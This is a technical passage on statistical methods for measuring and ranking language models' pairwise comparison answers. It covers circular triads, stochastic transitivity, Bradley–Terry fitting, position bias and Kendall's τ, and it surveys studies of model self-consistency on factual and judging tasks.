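These measures treat a 51% preference and a 99% preference alike. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) proposed a method that uses the strength of preferences. It uses least squares to give each entity a score so that the differences between scores are as close as possible to the observed preferences. The score differences are the rankable part of the data, and the remainder is the cyclic part. Unlike the minimum number of reversals, this is easy to compute for large sets.

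Suppose a model puts A above B 73% of the time, B above C 73% and A above C only 62%. In log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, these preferences are about 1, 1 and 0.5. A single set of scores would fit them exactly only if the third were the sum of the first two. The best-fitting scores for A, B and C are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which imply preferences of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The remainder is 0.5 in each comparison, and it favors A over B, B over C and C over A. Its squares add up to a third of the sum of the squared preferences, even though there is no circular triad.

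When some pairs have not been compared, the method can also detect inconsistency in loops that contain no complete triad, such as a ring of four entities with neither diagonal pair compared. Jiang and colleagues call this inconsistency the harmonic part. They suggest that when the inconsistency lies mostly within triads, the order of closely ranked entities is unreliable but the coarse order may still hold.

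Pokharel and colleagues describe ζ as a one-number summary of the part that lies within triads. The two rise and fall together, but they have different zero points when the data are plain wins and losses. If each win counts as 1 and each loss as −1, a perfectly transitive set of answers about 20 entities still leaves 30% of the total in the cyclic part. This is because, when A ranks above B and B above C, A's win over C should be larger than its win over B, but both count as 1. The split therefore suits probabilities better than single answers. Log-odds become infinite when a model picks the same entity every time, however, so counts from a few samples need smoothing first.

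### Dates and places

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest published test of contradictions in factual comparisons, in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*. They asked 12 models which of two artworks came out first, which of two people was born first, and where one American city or state lies relative to another. The test used 20 artworks, 20 "ancient" figures (their examples, such as the Norman writer Wace, are medieval), 20 recent figures such as Steve Jobs, 20 cities, and 51 entries in the set of states. For places, the models chose one of four directions, such as "northeast", and Lin and colleagues split each choice into an east–west and a north–south answer.

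The prompts asked for a step-by-step analysis before the answer, so the models could write down both dates or positions first. This should make contradictions rarer than they would be if the models answered immediately.

Lin and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders, so 20 entities gave 190 pairs and 380 answers. They ranked the entities mainly by number of wins and counted the answers that contradicted this ranking. The inconsistency score is that count divided by the number of pairs. On artworks, 8 of GPT-4o's 380 answers contradicted the ranking, which gives a score of 8/190, or 4.2%.

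The score also counts contradictions between the two orders of the same question, so it is not comparable with a ζ computed from averaged answers. A model that always answered "before" would score 100%, because one of its two answers about each pair must be wrong. A model that guessed would score between 50% and 100%, because half the pairs would get conflicting answers when the names were swapped, and no ordering could fit all the rest.

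The table gives the scores in percent.

| Model | Artworks | "Ancient" figures | Recent figures | Cities, east–west | Cities, north–south | States, east–west | States, north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4 | 18.5 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
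| o1-mini | 21.9 | 36.8 | 14.5 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2 | 57.1 | 63.0 | 74.8 | 75.1 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.2 | 56.1 | 50.1 | 83.9 | 17.9 | 73.8 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 82.2 | 25.5 | 88.2 | 24.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.8 | 55.8 | 32.1 | 37.7 | 23.2 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 56.4 | 83.7 | 64.4 | 82.4 | 59.4 | 89.7 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.0 | 67.4 | 64.2 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 68.6 | 70.6 |
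| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.7 | 61.1 | 49.6 | 62.6 | 43.5 | 58.4 | 35.7 |

The top five models did far better on places and recent figures than on artworks and "ancient" figures. Some of this difference is probably due to how close the dates were. All 20 artworks came out between 2000 and 2009, so at least ten of the 190 pairs share a year, and a model would need to know the month to order the works in those pairs. The birth dates of medieval people are also often uncertain.

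Unlike the other large models, Qwen3-235B scored like the small ones. Its scores were about as high (63% and 73%) on an invented map, where the prompt gave every coordinate and the model had nothing to recall. That points to a problem with how it handled the task, or with how its answers were read, more than to missing knowledge of American geography.

Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B were much less consistent from east to west than from north to south. Lin and colleagues attribute such differences to negative numbers. Longitudes in the United States are negative, so a place at −82° lies east of one at −91°, and a model that compares only the absolute values will get the order backwards. But a model that always ignored the minus sign would produce a mirror image of the map, with every east–west answer wrong and an inconsistency score of zero. Scores above 80% mean the models handled the sign differently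 from one question to the next, or their answers depended on which place came first.

Lin and colleagues read the models' explanations and found three main causes of inconsistency. Some models gave different dates for the same event in different answers. Others were biased toward one reply, such as "before". The third cause was faulty reasoning, including cases where a model analysed B before A and then did not reverse its conclusion. The first cause fits a version of recall-and-compare in which the recalled value varies, but the other two can produce contradictions even when the values are fixed and correct. Lin and colleagues do not say how common each cause was.

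Two of the smaller models were also trained on the dates and coordinates themselves. Afterwards, Llama-3-8B got every city's position right, up from 85%, but its inconsistency on cities rose by 3 percentage points to 33%. On artworks, its factual accuracy rose from 15% to 80%, while its inconsistency fell by only about 1 point. Qwen2-7B learned less and became more inconsistent on all five sets, by 9 to 23 points. Knowing the values was evidently not enough for these models to compare them consistently, though this kind of training can also damage a model's other abilities.

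The scores are upper bounds on the minimum number of reversals, since a better arrangement might exist. As a check, Lin and colleagues gave each entity a position on a line and adjusted the positions step by step to reduce the number and size of violations. The two methods' scores correlated at 0.98. For o1-mini on artworks, the second method found a better arrangement, lowering the score from 21.9% to 19.0%. For DeepSeek-V2-16B on recent figures, it gave 112%, which means that the arrangement contradicted more than half the answers and the opposite order would have contradicted fewer.

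### City populations and half-lives

In their newer test of 50 cities and 50 isotopes, Chawla and colleagues used probabilities instead of majority answers. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a model puts A above B at least half the time, and B above C at least half the time, it also puts A above C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires the model to put A above C at least as often as it puts A above B and at least as often as it puts B above C. The earlier example with 73%, 73% and 62% passes the weak test but fails the strong one.

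*JEV versus LLMs* reports 639 circular triads out of 82,160, and a ζ of 0.97, in a round robin of 80 survey responses, which have no factual order. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 98% of the triples it examined, but strong stochastic transitivity held in only 80%.

Chawla and colleagues measured how far the probability of A beating C fell short of the strong requirement, averaged over all triples. Because limited sampling produces some shortfall by itself, they simulated 1,000 sets of answers in which each probability depended only on the difference between the two entities' overall win rates, and subtracted the average simulated shortfall from the measured one. They did this separately for each of eight combinations of prompt and presentation order, so neither could account for the result.

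For city populations, the median excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B to 6.3 points for OLMo 3 7B. The medians for the other five models were between 1 and 3 points. In all six models with published figures for both tasks, the excess was larger for half-lives, which are presumably less familiar. Some of the seven models, such as DeepSeek-R1 14B, reason in writing before they answer, so these results are also weak evidence about immediate answers. Neither this study nor the one by Lin and colleagues tested the leading proprietary models of 2026.

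The nearly perfect result for Qwen 3.6 35B fits recall-and-compare, or any other method that uses a single scale. The excess in the other models is weaker evidence against recall-and-compare than it may seem, because the simulations assume that all entities are equally noisy. Suppose a model's figures for cities A and B hardly vary between questions, while its figure for C varies widely. The model could then put A above B 92% of the time, B above C 62% and A above C 69%. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, even though the model compares two recalled numbers every time.

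Weak stochastic transitivity is a fairer test of noisy recall. If the errors in the recalled values are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the city with the higher typical value wins more than half the time, however much the noise differs between cities. With enough samples per pair, the majority answers should contain no circular triads, so this kind of noise cannot explain any that remain.

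### Closeness and position as sources of cycles

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of cycles in a task without factual answers. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge which of two chatbots had replied better to an instruction. The chatbots came from trios whose members were either similar or clearly different in general quality.

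With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of instructions produced non-transitive verdicts when the three chatbots were far apart in quality, and 8.5% did when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% however close the chatbots were, probably because it could hardly distinguish their replies. Guessing would produce a rate of 25%.

Swapping the order of the two replies changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and on far fewer for GPT-4-Turbo. The more a judge's preferences depended on position, the more often they were non-transitive. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles when the swap changed none of the three verdicts, so position bias was not the only cause.

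Averaging the answers from both orders, instead of choosing one order at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. When a judge is strongly biased toward one position, averaging its two answers leaves a preference close to 50%, and tiny differences decide the winner. The same could happen with a model that nearly always picks the first river listed, so a low ζ after averaging may still be due to position bias.

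Closeness and position bias are also hard to separate, because position matters most when a model has no clear preference. *JEV versus LLMs* reports that swapping the order of two statements changed the winner in 11% of pairs where the model gave its choice a probability of 50% to 70%. The winner never changed in the 12,103 pairs where the probability was above 95%.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the remaining cycles resemble rock-paper-scissors, with different criteria deciding different comparisons. Unlike quality, length has only one aspect, but a model that also uses fame can produce the same kind of cycle. Suppose it picks the more famous river when the two differ greatly in fame and the longer one otherwise. River A is the longest and least famous, C is the shortest and most famous, and B is in between on both. A beats B and B beats C on length, because each pair is close in fame,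 but C beats A on fame. The rule involves no noise or position bias, so asking the questions again would produce the same cycle. Circular triads that survive repetition and order swaps may therefore indicate that a model recalls values for some pairs and relies on a cue for others.

### Consistency and stability across runs

A model can have a high ζ and still produce a different ranking on the next run. Pokharel and colleagues therefore treat consistency within a run and stability between runs as separate properties. Their procedure for shuffling the candidates at random always has a ζ of 1, but its rankings from different runs are unrelated. A procedure that always gives the same contradictory answers has a low ζ, even though its ranking never changes.

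Pokharel and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of triage cases, three of households seeking help with housing and one of emergency patients. The cases have no factual order, only priority labels assigned by people, so the results measure consistency, not knowledge. Each model ran twice, each time comparing a different random 40% of the pairs. The researchers compared the two rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

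On the 698 families, Llama-3-8B had a higher ζ than Qwen2.5-7B (0.87 against 0.79), but its rankings were less stable (a τ of 0.88 against 0.93). On all four sets, Llama had the highest ζ and Qwen had the highest τ, although the three models' τ values on emergency patients were within 0.003 of one another.

In the simulation with 30 entities, raising the share of observed pairs from 20% to 100% increased the average τ between runs from about 0.55 to 1, while the estimate of ζ stayed the same. An unstable ranking with a high ζ therefore usually needs more comparisons. Adding pairs will not improve a low ζ. For factual questions, it also helps to repeat the same pairs in each run, because if two runs cover different pairs, a low τ could mean either that the model changed its answers or that each run lacked part of the data.

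Comparing ζ between sets of different sizes requires care. If a model errs only between rivers of similar length and the experimenter adds ever shorter rivers, the number of circular triads grows roughly in proportion to n while the maximum grows with n³, so ζ approaches 1 even though the model has not improved. If instead a constant share r of all triads is circular, ζ approaches 1 − 4r.

Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of circular triads stayed constant as the number of cases changed, and concluded that the models' errors do not follow the first pattern. But they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets of the same set, and a random subset has the same share on average as the whole set, whatever causes the errors. Their result is therefore consistent with both patterns. It does mean that we can use a round robin of 30 randomly chosen rivers to estimate how often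 a model would contradict itself over several hundred.

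## Fitting one ranking to the answers

Experimenters usually fit the ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. The model gives an order, distances between the entities, and a predicted probability for every pair. The experimenter can check these probabilities against the answers.

### The Bradley–Terry model

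The model gives each entity i a positive number πᵢ, its strength, and assumes that an answer puts i above j with probability

P(i above j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

An entity with strength 4 should therefore beat one with strength 2 in two answers out of three. Only the ratios between strengths matter, since doubling every strength leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, so an entity's strength is its odds of beating an average entity.

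The logarithm of the strength, θᵢ, is often more convenient because the log-odds of i beating j are θᵢ − θⱼ. A difference of 0 means i has a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 3 means 95%.

A noisy version of recall-and-compare leads to almost the same model. Suppose a language model retrieves its usual figure for each entity plus a random error, and picks the larger result. If the errors follow the same distribution for every entity, the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two usual figures. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that errors with a particular skewed distribution, the Gumbel, give the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Normally distributed errors give the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes as quite similar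 in practice. If A beats B two thirds of the time and B beats C two thirds of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 80.0% of the time, and Thurstone–Mosteller predicts 80.5%. A good fit is therefore compatible with noisy recall, but answers based on a noisy sense of each entity's fame would fit just as well.

### Finding the strengths

Let wᵢⱼ be the number of answers that put i above j. The likelihood of a set of strengths is the probability that they give to all the answers together. Its logarithm is

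log L = Σ wᵢⱼ log( πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) )

where the sum includes each pair twice, once for each possible winner. The best-fitting strengths are the ones that make this as large as possible. At that point, every entity satisfies

Wᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

where Wᵢ is the entity's total number of wins and nᵢⱼ is the number of answers about i and j. The right-hand side is the number of wins that the model predicts, so the fitted model gives each entity exactly as many wins as it really had.

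No formula solves these equations directly, but a simple procedure from Newman's paper does:

1. Give every entity a strength of 1.
2. Take the first entity, i. For each answer it won against some j, add πⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ) to one total. For each answer it lost, add 1/(πᵢ + πⱼ) to another. The first total divided by the second is the entity's new strength.
3. Do the same for each of the other entities in turn, always using the latest strengths.
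4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the strengths stop changing, then rescale them.

Suppose there are 30 answers about each pair of three entities, A, B and C. A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times, and A beats C 24 times. In the first step, A's new strength is (20 × ½ + 24 × ½) / (10 × ½ + 6 × ½) = 22/8 = 2.75. The strengths of A, B and C are in the ratio 3.58 : 2.18 : 1 after one full round and 4.06 : 1.98 : 1 after two. They settle at 4 : 2 : 1, which fits the data exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) both equal 20/30 and 4/(4 + 1) equals 24/30.

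Zermelo's original procedure reaches the same answer more slowly. On simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, it took an average of 1,270 rounds, while Newman's took 12. However, Han, Lu and Xu (2026) proved that Newman's procedure may never converge if it updates all the strengths at once instead of one at a time (*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*). With 20 or 100 entities, speed hardly matters, and ordinary logistic regression software can also fit the model.

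### When counting wins is enough

If the experimenter has asked about every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking is the same as the ranking by number of wins. Suppose that i has a greater strength than k. The Bradley–Terry model predicts more wins for i than for k against every other entity, and more than half the wins for i when the two meet. Since the predicted totals equal the actual ones, i must have won more often than k. The same argument applies to probabilities if each one counts as a fraction of a win.

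The Bradley–Terry model becomes useful for ranking when some pairs are missing or some have more answers than others. Suppose the experimenter asks 30 times each about A and B, B and C, and C and D, and the first entity in each pair wins 20 times. B and C both have a win rate of 50%, even though B usually beats C. The fitted strengths of A, B, C and D are 8 : 4 : 2 : 1, which places B above C because the model accounts for B having lost to a stronger opponent than C did. If the experimenter had asked about A and B 60 times, with the same share of wins, B's win rate would be 44%, below C's, but the fitted strengths would not change.

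Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, measured how much this matters. They had five open models compare machine-written summaries, 16 for each news article, and checked the resulting rankings against human grades. The table gives the Spearman correlation with the human ranking (1 means identical), averaged here over the five models.

| Method | 20% of comparisons | All comparisons |
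|---|---|---|
| Share of wins | 0.295 | 0.378 |
| Bradley–Terry on wins and losses | 0.317 | 0.378 |
| Average probability | 0.324 | 0.380 |
| Bradley–Terry on probabilities | 0.358 | 0.380 |

The Bradley–Terry model made practically no difference when all the comparisons were used. With only a fifth of them, it helped a little when the data were wins and losses and considerably more when they were probabilities. *Who can we trust?* (2026) calls the version with probabilities "soft Bradley–Terry". This version counts a 90% preference for A as 0.9 of a win for A and 0.1 of a win for B.

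### When no finite fit exists

In the example of the six invented lakes, A, B and C never lose to D, E or F. Adding 1 to the log-strengths of A, B and C leaves every prediction within the two groups unchanged and makes all nine answers between the groups more probable. If the difference in log-strength were 2 in all nine pairs, the joint probability of those answers would be 32%, and if it were 5, 94%. The fit keeps improving as the gap between the groups widens, so the estimated gap grows without limit. A computer program will stop at some point, but the gap it reports depends on when it stops.

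A unique finite fit exists only if the entities form one strongly connected group, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every entity to every other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) credits this condition to a 1957 paper by Ford. Factual comparisons will often fail it, because a model with even basic knowledge of rivers will never rank the Thames above the Nile. If all the answers fit one ordering, each entity is its own group and the gap between any two fitted scores is infinite.

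Regularisation fixes this by adding a little artificial evidence that the entities are equal, which limits how far apart their strengths can get. Newman gives each entity one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. For the six lakes, the resulting log-strengths are 0.92 for A, B and C, −0.30 for E, −0.94 for D and −1.74 for F. The fitted model predicts that A beats E 77% of the time, although A won their only comparison. If the imaginary wins and losses count only a tenth as much, the gap between A and E grows from 1.2 to about 2.7 and the prediction rises to 94%. The order of the lakes is the same in both fits, but the distances between them depend largely on how much weight the experimenter gives the imaginary wins and losses.

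*Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) compares this method with two others. One is a ridge penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the sum of the squared log-strengths from the log-likelihood. The other adds a fraction δ of a win to each side of every pair. A convenient way to choose δ is to decide how likely A should be to beat B again after beating it once, when nothing else is known about either. The predicted chance is (1+δ)/(1+2δ), which is 75% for a δ of 0.5 and 99% for a δ of 1/98.

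Glickman applied all three methods to the 2025 Major League Baseball season, which has a finite fit even without them. They reduced the difference in log-strength between the best and worst teams from 1.365 to between 0.82 and 0.91. With the imaginary opponent, the best team's estimated chance of beating the worst fell from 80% to 71%. All three methods also reversed the order of two nearly equal teams, the Toronto Blue Jays and the Philadelphia Phillies. This can happen because baseball teams do not all play each other equally often. In a balanced round robin, all three methods still rank teams by number of wins, so the ranking does not change.

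Regularised distances can look more informative than they are. If a model gives one answer per pair and all its answers fit one ordering, the regularised strengths depend only on the number of entities and the size of the penalty. Twenty rivers whose lengths differ by a few kilometres would get the same strengths as twenty whose lengths differ by thousands. The experimenter needs repeated samples or the model's answer probabilities to learn anything about distances. Probabilities also prevent infinite gaps if none is exactly 0 or 1, because every entity then has at least a fraction of a win against every other.

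### Answers that no single scale can fit

Suppose that in the three-entity example A beats C only 15 times out of 30, while A still beats B 20 times and B still beats C 20 times. A then has 35 wins, B has 30 and C has 25. The fitted log-strengths are about 0.225, 0 and −0.225.

| Pair | Observed share | Fitted probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.667 | 0.556 | +0.111 |
| B beats C | 0.667 | 0.556 | +0.111 |
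| C beats A | 0.500 | 0.389 | +0.111 |

The fitted model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.611, which is 0.111 higher than in the table. The three differences must be equal in size because each entity's predicted total wins match its actual total. If A beats B more often than predicted, it must beat C less often than predicted by the same amount, and the same reasoning applies to B and C. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A more often than predicted, and no change to the strengths can remove this error.

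These answers violate strong stochastic transitivity, because A beats C less often than it beats B, and they only just satisfy the weak version. Fang and colleagues note that the strong version holds in the Bradley–Terry model and in every other model where the chance of winning rises with the difference between two scores. Replacing the Bradley–Terry curve with another such curve would therefore not fit the answers exactly.

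Answers can satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and still not fit the Bradley–Terry model. If A beat C 21 times out of 30, the requirement would hold, but an exact Bradley–Terry fit would require 24 wins. This could happen if the language model sometimes picks at random, which limits how often any entity can win and makes distant pairs look closer than the differences between their neighbors imply. A poor fit may therefore mean only that the curve has the wrong shape, so it helps to check whether the errors run around cycles, as they do here, or mostly affect distant pairs.

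The experimenter can test whether chance could explain the differences. For each pair, the experimenter squares the difference between the observed share and the fitted probability p, multiplies it by the number of answers, and divides it by p(1−p). In the example, the sum over the three pairs is about 4.6. The degrees of freedom equal the number of pairs minus the number of independent strengths, or 3 − 2 = 1. If the model were correct, a sum at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. With 20 entities, the test would have 190 − 19 = 171 degrees of freedom. With only a few answers per pair, it is safer to simulate many sets of answers from the fitted model and see how often they fit at least as badly as the real ones.

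The test assumes that the answers are independent, as does the usual way of fitting the model, according to *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025). Thirty greedy answers to the same question are one answer copied 30 times. Thirty random samples are independent, but they measure the model's preference under only one wording. If the experimenter uses ten wordings and draws three samples from each, samples from the same wording will tend to agree, and the test will find significant differences too often.

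The size of the errors usually matters more than their statistical significance. With 300 answers per pair and the same shares of wins, the errors would still be 0.111, but the test statistic would be ten times as large. If the experimenter reads the probabilities directly, there is no sampling error, so any departure from the model, however small, is real for that prompt.

Even a real cyclic error does not rule out recall-and-compare, since the model may recall some values less reliably than others.

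Even an exact fit leaves the strengths uncertain. In the first three-entity example, the log-strengths of A and B differ by 0.69, with a standard error of about 0.33. The answers about A and B alone would give a standard error of 0.39, so the comparisons with C reduce it only slightly. For regularised fits, Glickman recommends estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty.

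### Adding a position term

If a model tends to pick the entity that the question names first, the experimenter can estimate that tendency together with the strengths. When the question names i first, the log-odds of i beating j become

θᵢ − θⱼ + γ

where γ is positive if the model favors the first name and negative if it favors the second. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a Bradley–Terry model with such a term over average win rates. The idea is much older than language models. *DIAL* traces it to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver, and sports statisticians use the same term for home advantage.

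The position term avoids the distortion from averaging the two orders. In the earlier example, the model picked X over Y 99.8% of the time when X came first and 12% of the time when X came second, so the log-odds are about 6 and −2. Solving θ_X − θ_Y + γ = 6 and θ_X − θ_Y − γ = −2 gives a difference in log-strength of 2 and a γ of 4. A difference of 2 means that the model would pick X 88% of the time without the position bias.

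A constant γ also explains why position matters most for close pairs. If γ is 1, an even choice becomes 73% or 27%, depending on the order, so the order decides the winner. A 95% preference changes only to 98% or 87%, and the winner stays the same.

With a position term, the experimenter can ask about each pair in only one order and use the saved questions to cover more pairs. Liusie and colleagues tried this with Llama2-7B, which gave the first-named text an average probability of 78%, and with Mistral-7B, which gave it 51%. The correction greatly improved the rankings from Llama2-7B and hardly changed those from Mistral-7B. Corrected single-order questions produced rankings about as good as those from both orders, and often better when there were few comparisons. The experimenter should still vary which entity comes first. If the model always picks the first name, γ grows without limit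 and the answers contain no information about the strengths.

A similar term can detect whether a model favors the more famous name regardless of the question. The experimenter can estimate this effect by adding the difference in fame to the log-odds for "Which is larger?" and subtracting it for "Which is smaller?", because no fixed set of strengths can produce an effect that changes sign between the two questions. If the model instead treats fame as evidence of size, the strengths absorb the effect completely, and no extra term can separate it from knowledge.

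### Other ways to compute a ranking

**Random walks.** Rank Centrality uses a walker who, at each step, picks a random opponent of the current entity and moves to it with a probability equal to the opponent's share of wins between the two. Strong entities are hard to leave, so the share of time the walker spends at each entity can serve as its strength. In the three-entity example with an exact fit, this gives 4 : 2 : 1, the same as the Bradley–Terry model. When A beats C only 15 times, it gives about 1.55 : 1.18 : 1, while the Bradley–Terry model gives 1.57 : 1.25 : 1. Newman notes that methods of this kind come close to the maximum-likelihood solution and can be fast. They have the same problem with separate groups. Among the six lakes, the walker would end up moving between A, B and C forever, and D, E and F would get a strength of zero.

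**Fewest reversals.** The ordering that needs the fewest reversals does not depend on how strong the preferences are. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) gives a four-item example in which this matters. Dividing the example's log-odds by ten leaves both of the paper's orderings unchanged and gives these preferences: C beats A 92% of the time, A beats B 82%, A beats D 69%, D beats C 65%, B beats C 62% and B beats D 55%.

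The ordering A, B, D, C contradicts only one of the six preferences, but that one is the strongest, the 92% preference for C over A. The ordering C, A, B, D contradicts two weak preferences and has the highest likelihood if the six preferences are independent. The Bradley–Terry model gives a third ordering, C, A, D, B. If the language model compares noisy recalled values, its strong preferences are more likely to be right than its weak ones, which favors the second ordering over the first. When the majority answers contain no cycle, the ordering that contradicts the fewest preferences always has the highest likelihood too.

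Like the ordering with the fewest reversals, the highest-likelihood ordering is slow to find for large sets. An exact search took Liu and colleagues 0.44 seconds for 18 items, but each extra item roughly doubles the time. Their faster method is exact only when the preferences have a particular two-dimensional structure, and it needs data on every pair. They tested it on 3,600 sets of seven chatbots that language models had graded. A third of these sets contained a cycle, and in those sets the faster method's orderings fitted the preferences better than the Bradley–Terry orderings did. The test measured fit to the judges' preferences and did not compare the orderings with the truth.

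In *Ranking Entities along Conceptual Space Dimensions with LLMs*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2024) made an early comparison of ways to turn a language model's pairwise answers into a ranking. They trained Llama3-8B on comparisons of things other than food, including numerical facts such as river lengths, and then had it compare 590 foods by taste. They used either 5 or 30 judgments per food.

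One of their methods scored each food by its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. The other was a support vector machine, which gives each food a weight and is fitted to make every winner's weight exceed the loser's by as wide a margin as possible. The table gives the Spearman correlations with the ratings of a panel of trained tasters.

| Taste | Wins, 5 judgments | Margins, 5 judgments | Wins, 30 judgments | Margins, 30 judgments |
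|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 0.599 | 0.604 | 0.653 | 0.664 |
| Salty | 0.665 | 0.659 | 0.722 | 0.735 |
| Sour | 0.473 | 0.480 | 0.488 | 0.509 |
| Bitter | 0.411 | 0.383 | 0.449 | 0.454 |
| Umami | 0.595 | 0.596 | 0.630 | 0.639 |
| Fatty | 0.605 | 0.623 | 0.668 | 0.672 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.558 | 0.602 | 0.612 |

The two methods were equally good on average with 5 judgments, and the margin method was about 0.01 better with 30. Asking for more judgments improved both methods by four or five times that difference. Kumar and colleagues did not test the Bradley–Terry model, and their taste ratings are less clear-cut than lengths or populations.

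They also ranked countries by population with a version of the model trained only on numerical facts. The ranking put Egypt fourth and the United States seventh, although the United States has about three times as many people. Since the method worked well elsewhere, the model's answers were probably wrong, and no way of combining them could have corrected that.

**A comparison of five methods.** *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* used Kendall's τ to compare four language models' rankings of eight summarisation systems with human rankings. All five ranking methods gave a τ of 0.643 for Qwen-2.5-72B and 0.071 for Mistral-Small. The table gives the results for the other two models. The Schulze method puts X above Y if the strongest chain of majority wins from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X.

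| Method | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wins | 0.571 | 0.714 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.571 | 0.714 |
| Number of opponents beaten | 0.571 | 0.714 |
| Schulze | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Fewest reversals | 0.643 | 0.643 |

The first two rows agree, as they should when every pair has the same number of answers. The data are too limited to support the paper's conclusion that minimising reversals adds noise to the ranking. Eight systems make 28 pairs, so changing the order of one pair changes τ by 2/28, or 0.071. Every difference in the table is exactly that size, and the method with the fewest reversals was better for one model and worse for the other. For Mistral-Small, none of the five methods produced a useful ranking.

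**Models without a single scale.** Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, let each pair have its own log-odds but limit how complicated the overall pattern can be. Without a limit, a model of 20 entities could set all 190 pairwise preferences freely, so it would fit any data perfectly and predict nothing about missing pairs. The Bradley–Terry model has only 19 independent strengths for the same 20 entities.

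Lee and Chen tested both models on matches left out of the fit. In the strategy game StarCraft II, where different tactics beat each other, their model predicted 76.6% of the winners and the Bradley–Terry model predicted 71.3%. In professional tennis, the Bradley–Terry model was slightly better, with 65.8% compared to 65.2%.

Such a model does not assume that a global ranking exists, so it cannot replace the fitted ranking. But the same comparison would be a useful test of a language model's answers. If the more flexible model predicts the left-out pairs better, the answers contain a regular pattern that a single scale cannot represent. The mixture of fame and length described earlier would produce such a pattern. If the more flexible model does no better, the contradictions are probably noise, or there are too few answers to tell.

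### Matching the method to the design

The choice depends mainly on which pairs the experimenter has asked about and whether the distances between entities matter.

| Design or purpose | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Every pair, equally often in both orders, to get a ranking | Number of wins or average probability |
| Every pair, with repeated samples or probabilities, to get distances | Bradley–Terry with a position term and slight regularisation |
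| Missing pairs or unequal numbers of answers | Bradley–Terry with the same additions, using probabilities if possible |
| Every pair among about 20 entities or fewer, with cycles in the majority answers | Highest-likelihood ordering, alongside the ranking by wins |
| Cyclic errors that remain after repetition and order swaps | Bradley–Terry and a model without a single scale, compared on left-out pairs |

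If the Bradley–Terry model is needed because some pairs are missing, the remaining comparisons should still connect all the entities, directly or through other entities. If no comparisons link one set of entities to another, regularisation will still produce a ranking, but there will be no evidence for how the two sets rank relative to each other.

Computing the ranking by number of wins, with the Bradley–Terry model and as the highest-likelihood ordering also shows which rivers' positions depend on the choice of method. For those rivers, the experimenter can report a range of positions instead of a single rank.

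## Scoring the fitted ranking against the true values

The fitted ranking summarises a model's answers, right or wrong. To measure its accuracy, the experimenter compares it with the true ordering, usually using Kendall's τ, introduced in 1938.

### Kendall's τ, ties and Spearman's ρ

Let C be the number of pairs that the two orderings put the same way round, D the number they put opposite ways round, and N = n(n−1)/2 the number of all pairs. Then

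τ = (C − D) / N

If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's τ, so a τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are right. Conversely, a pairwise accuracy of a corresponds to a τ of 2a − 1. An accuracy of 75% and a τ of 0.5 therefore describe the same level of agreement, although the first number looks much better.

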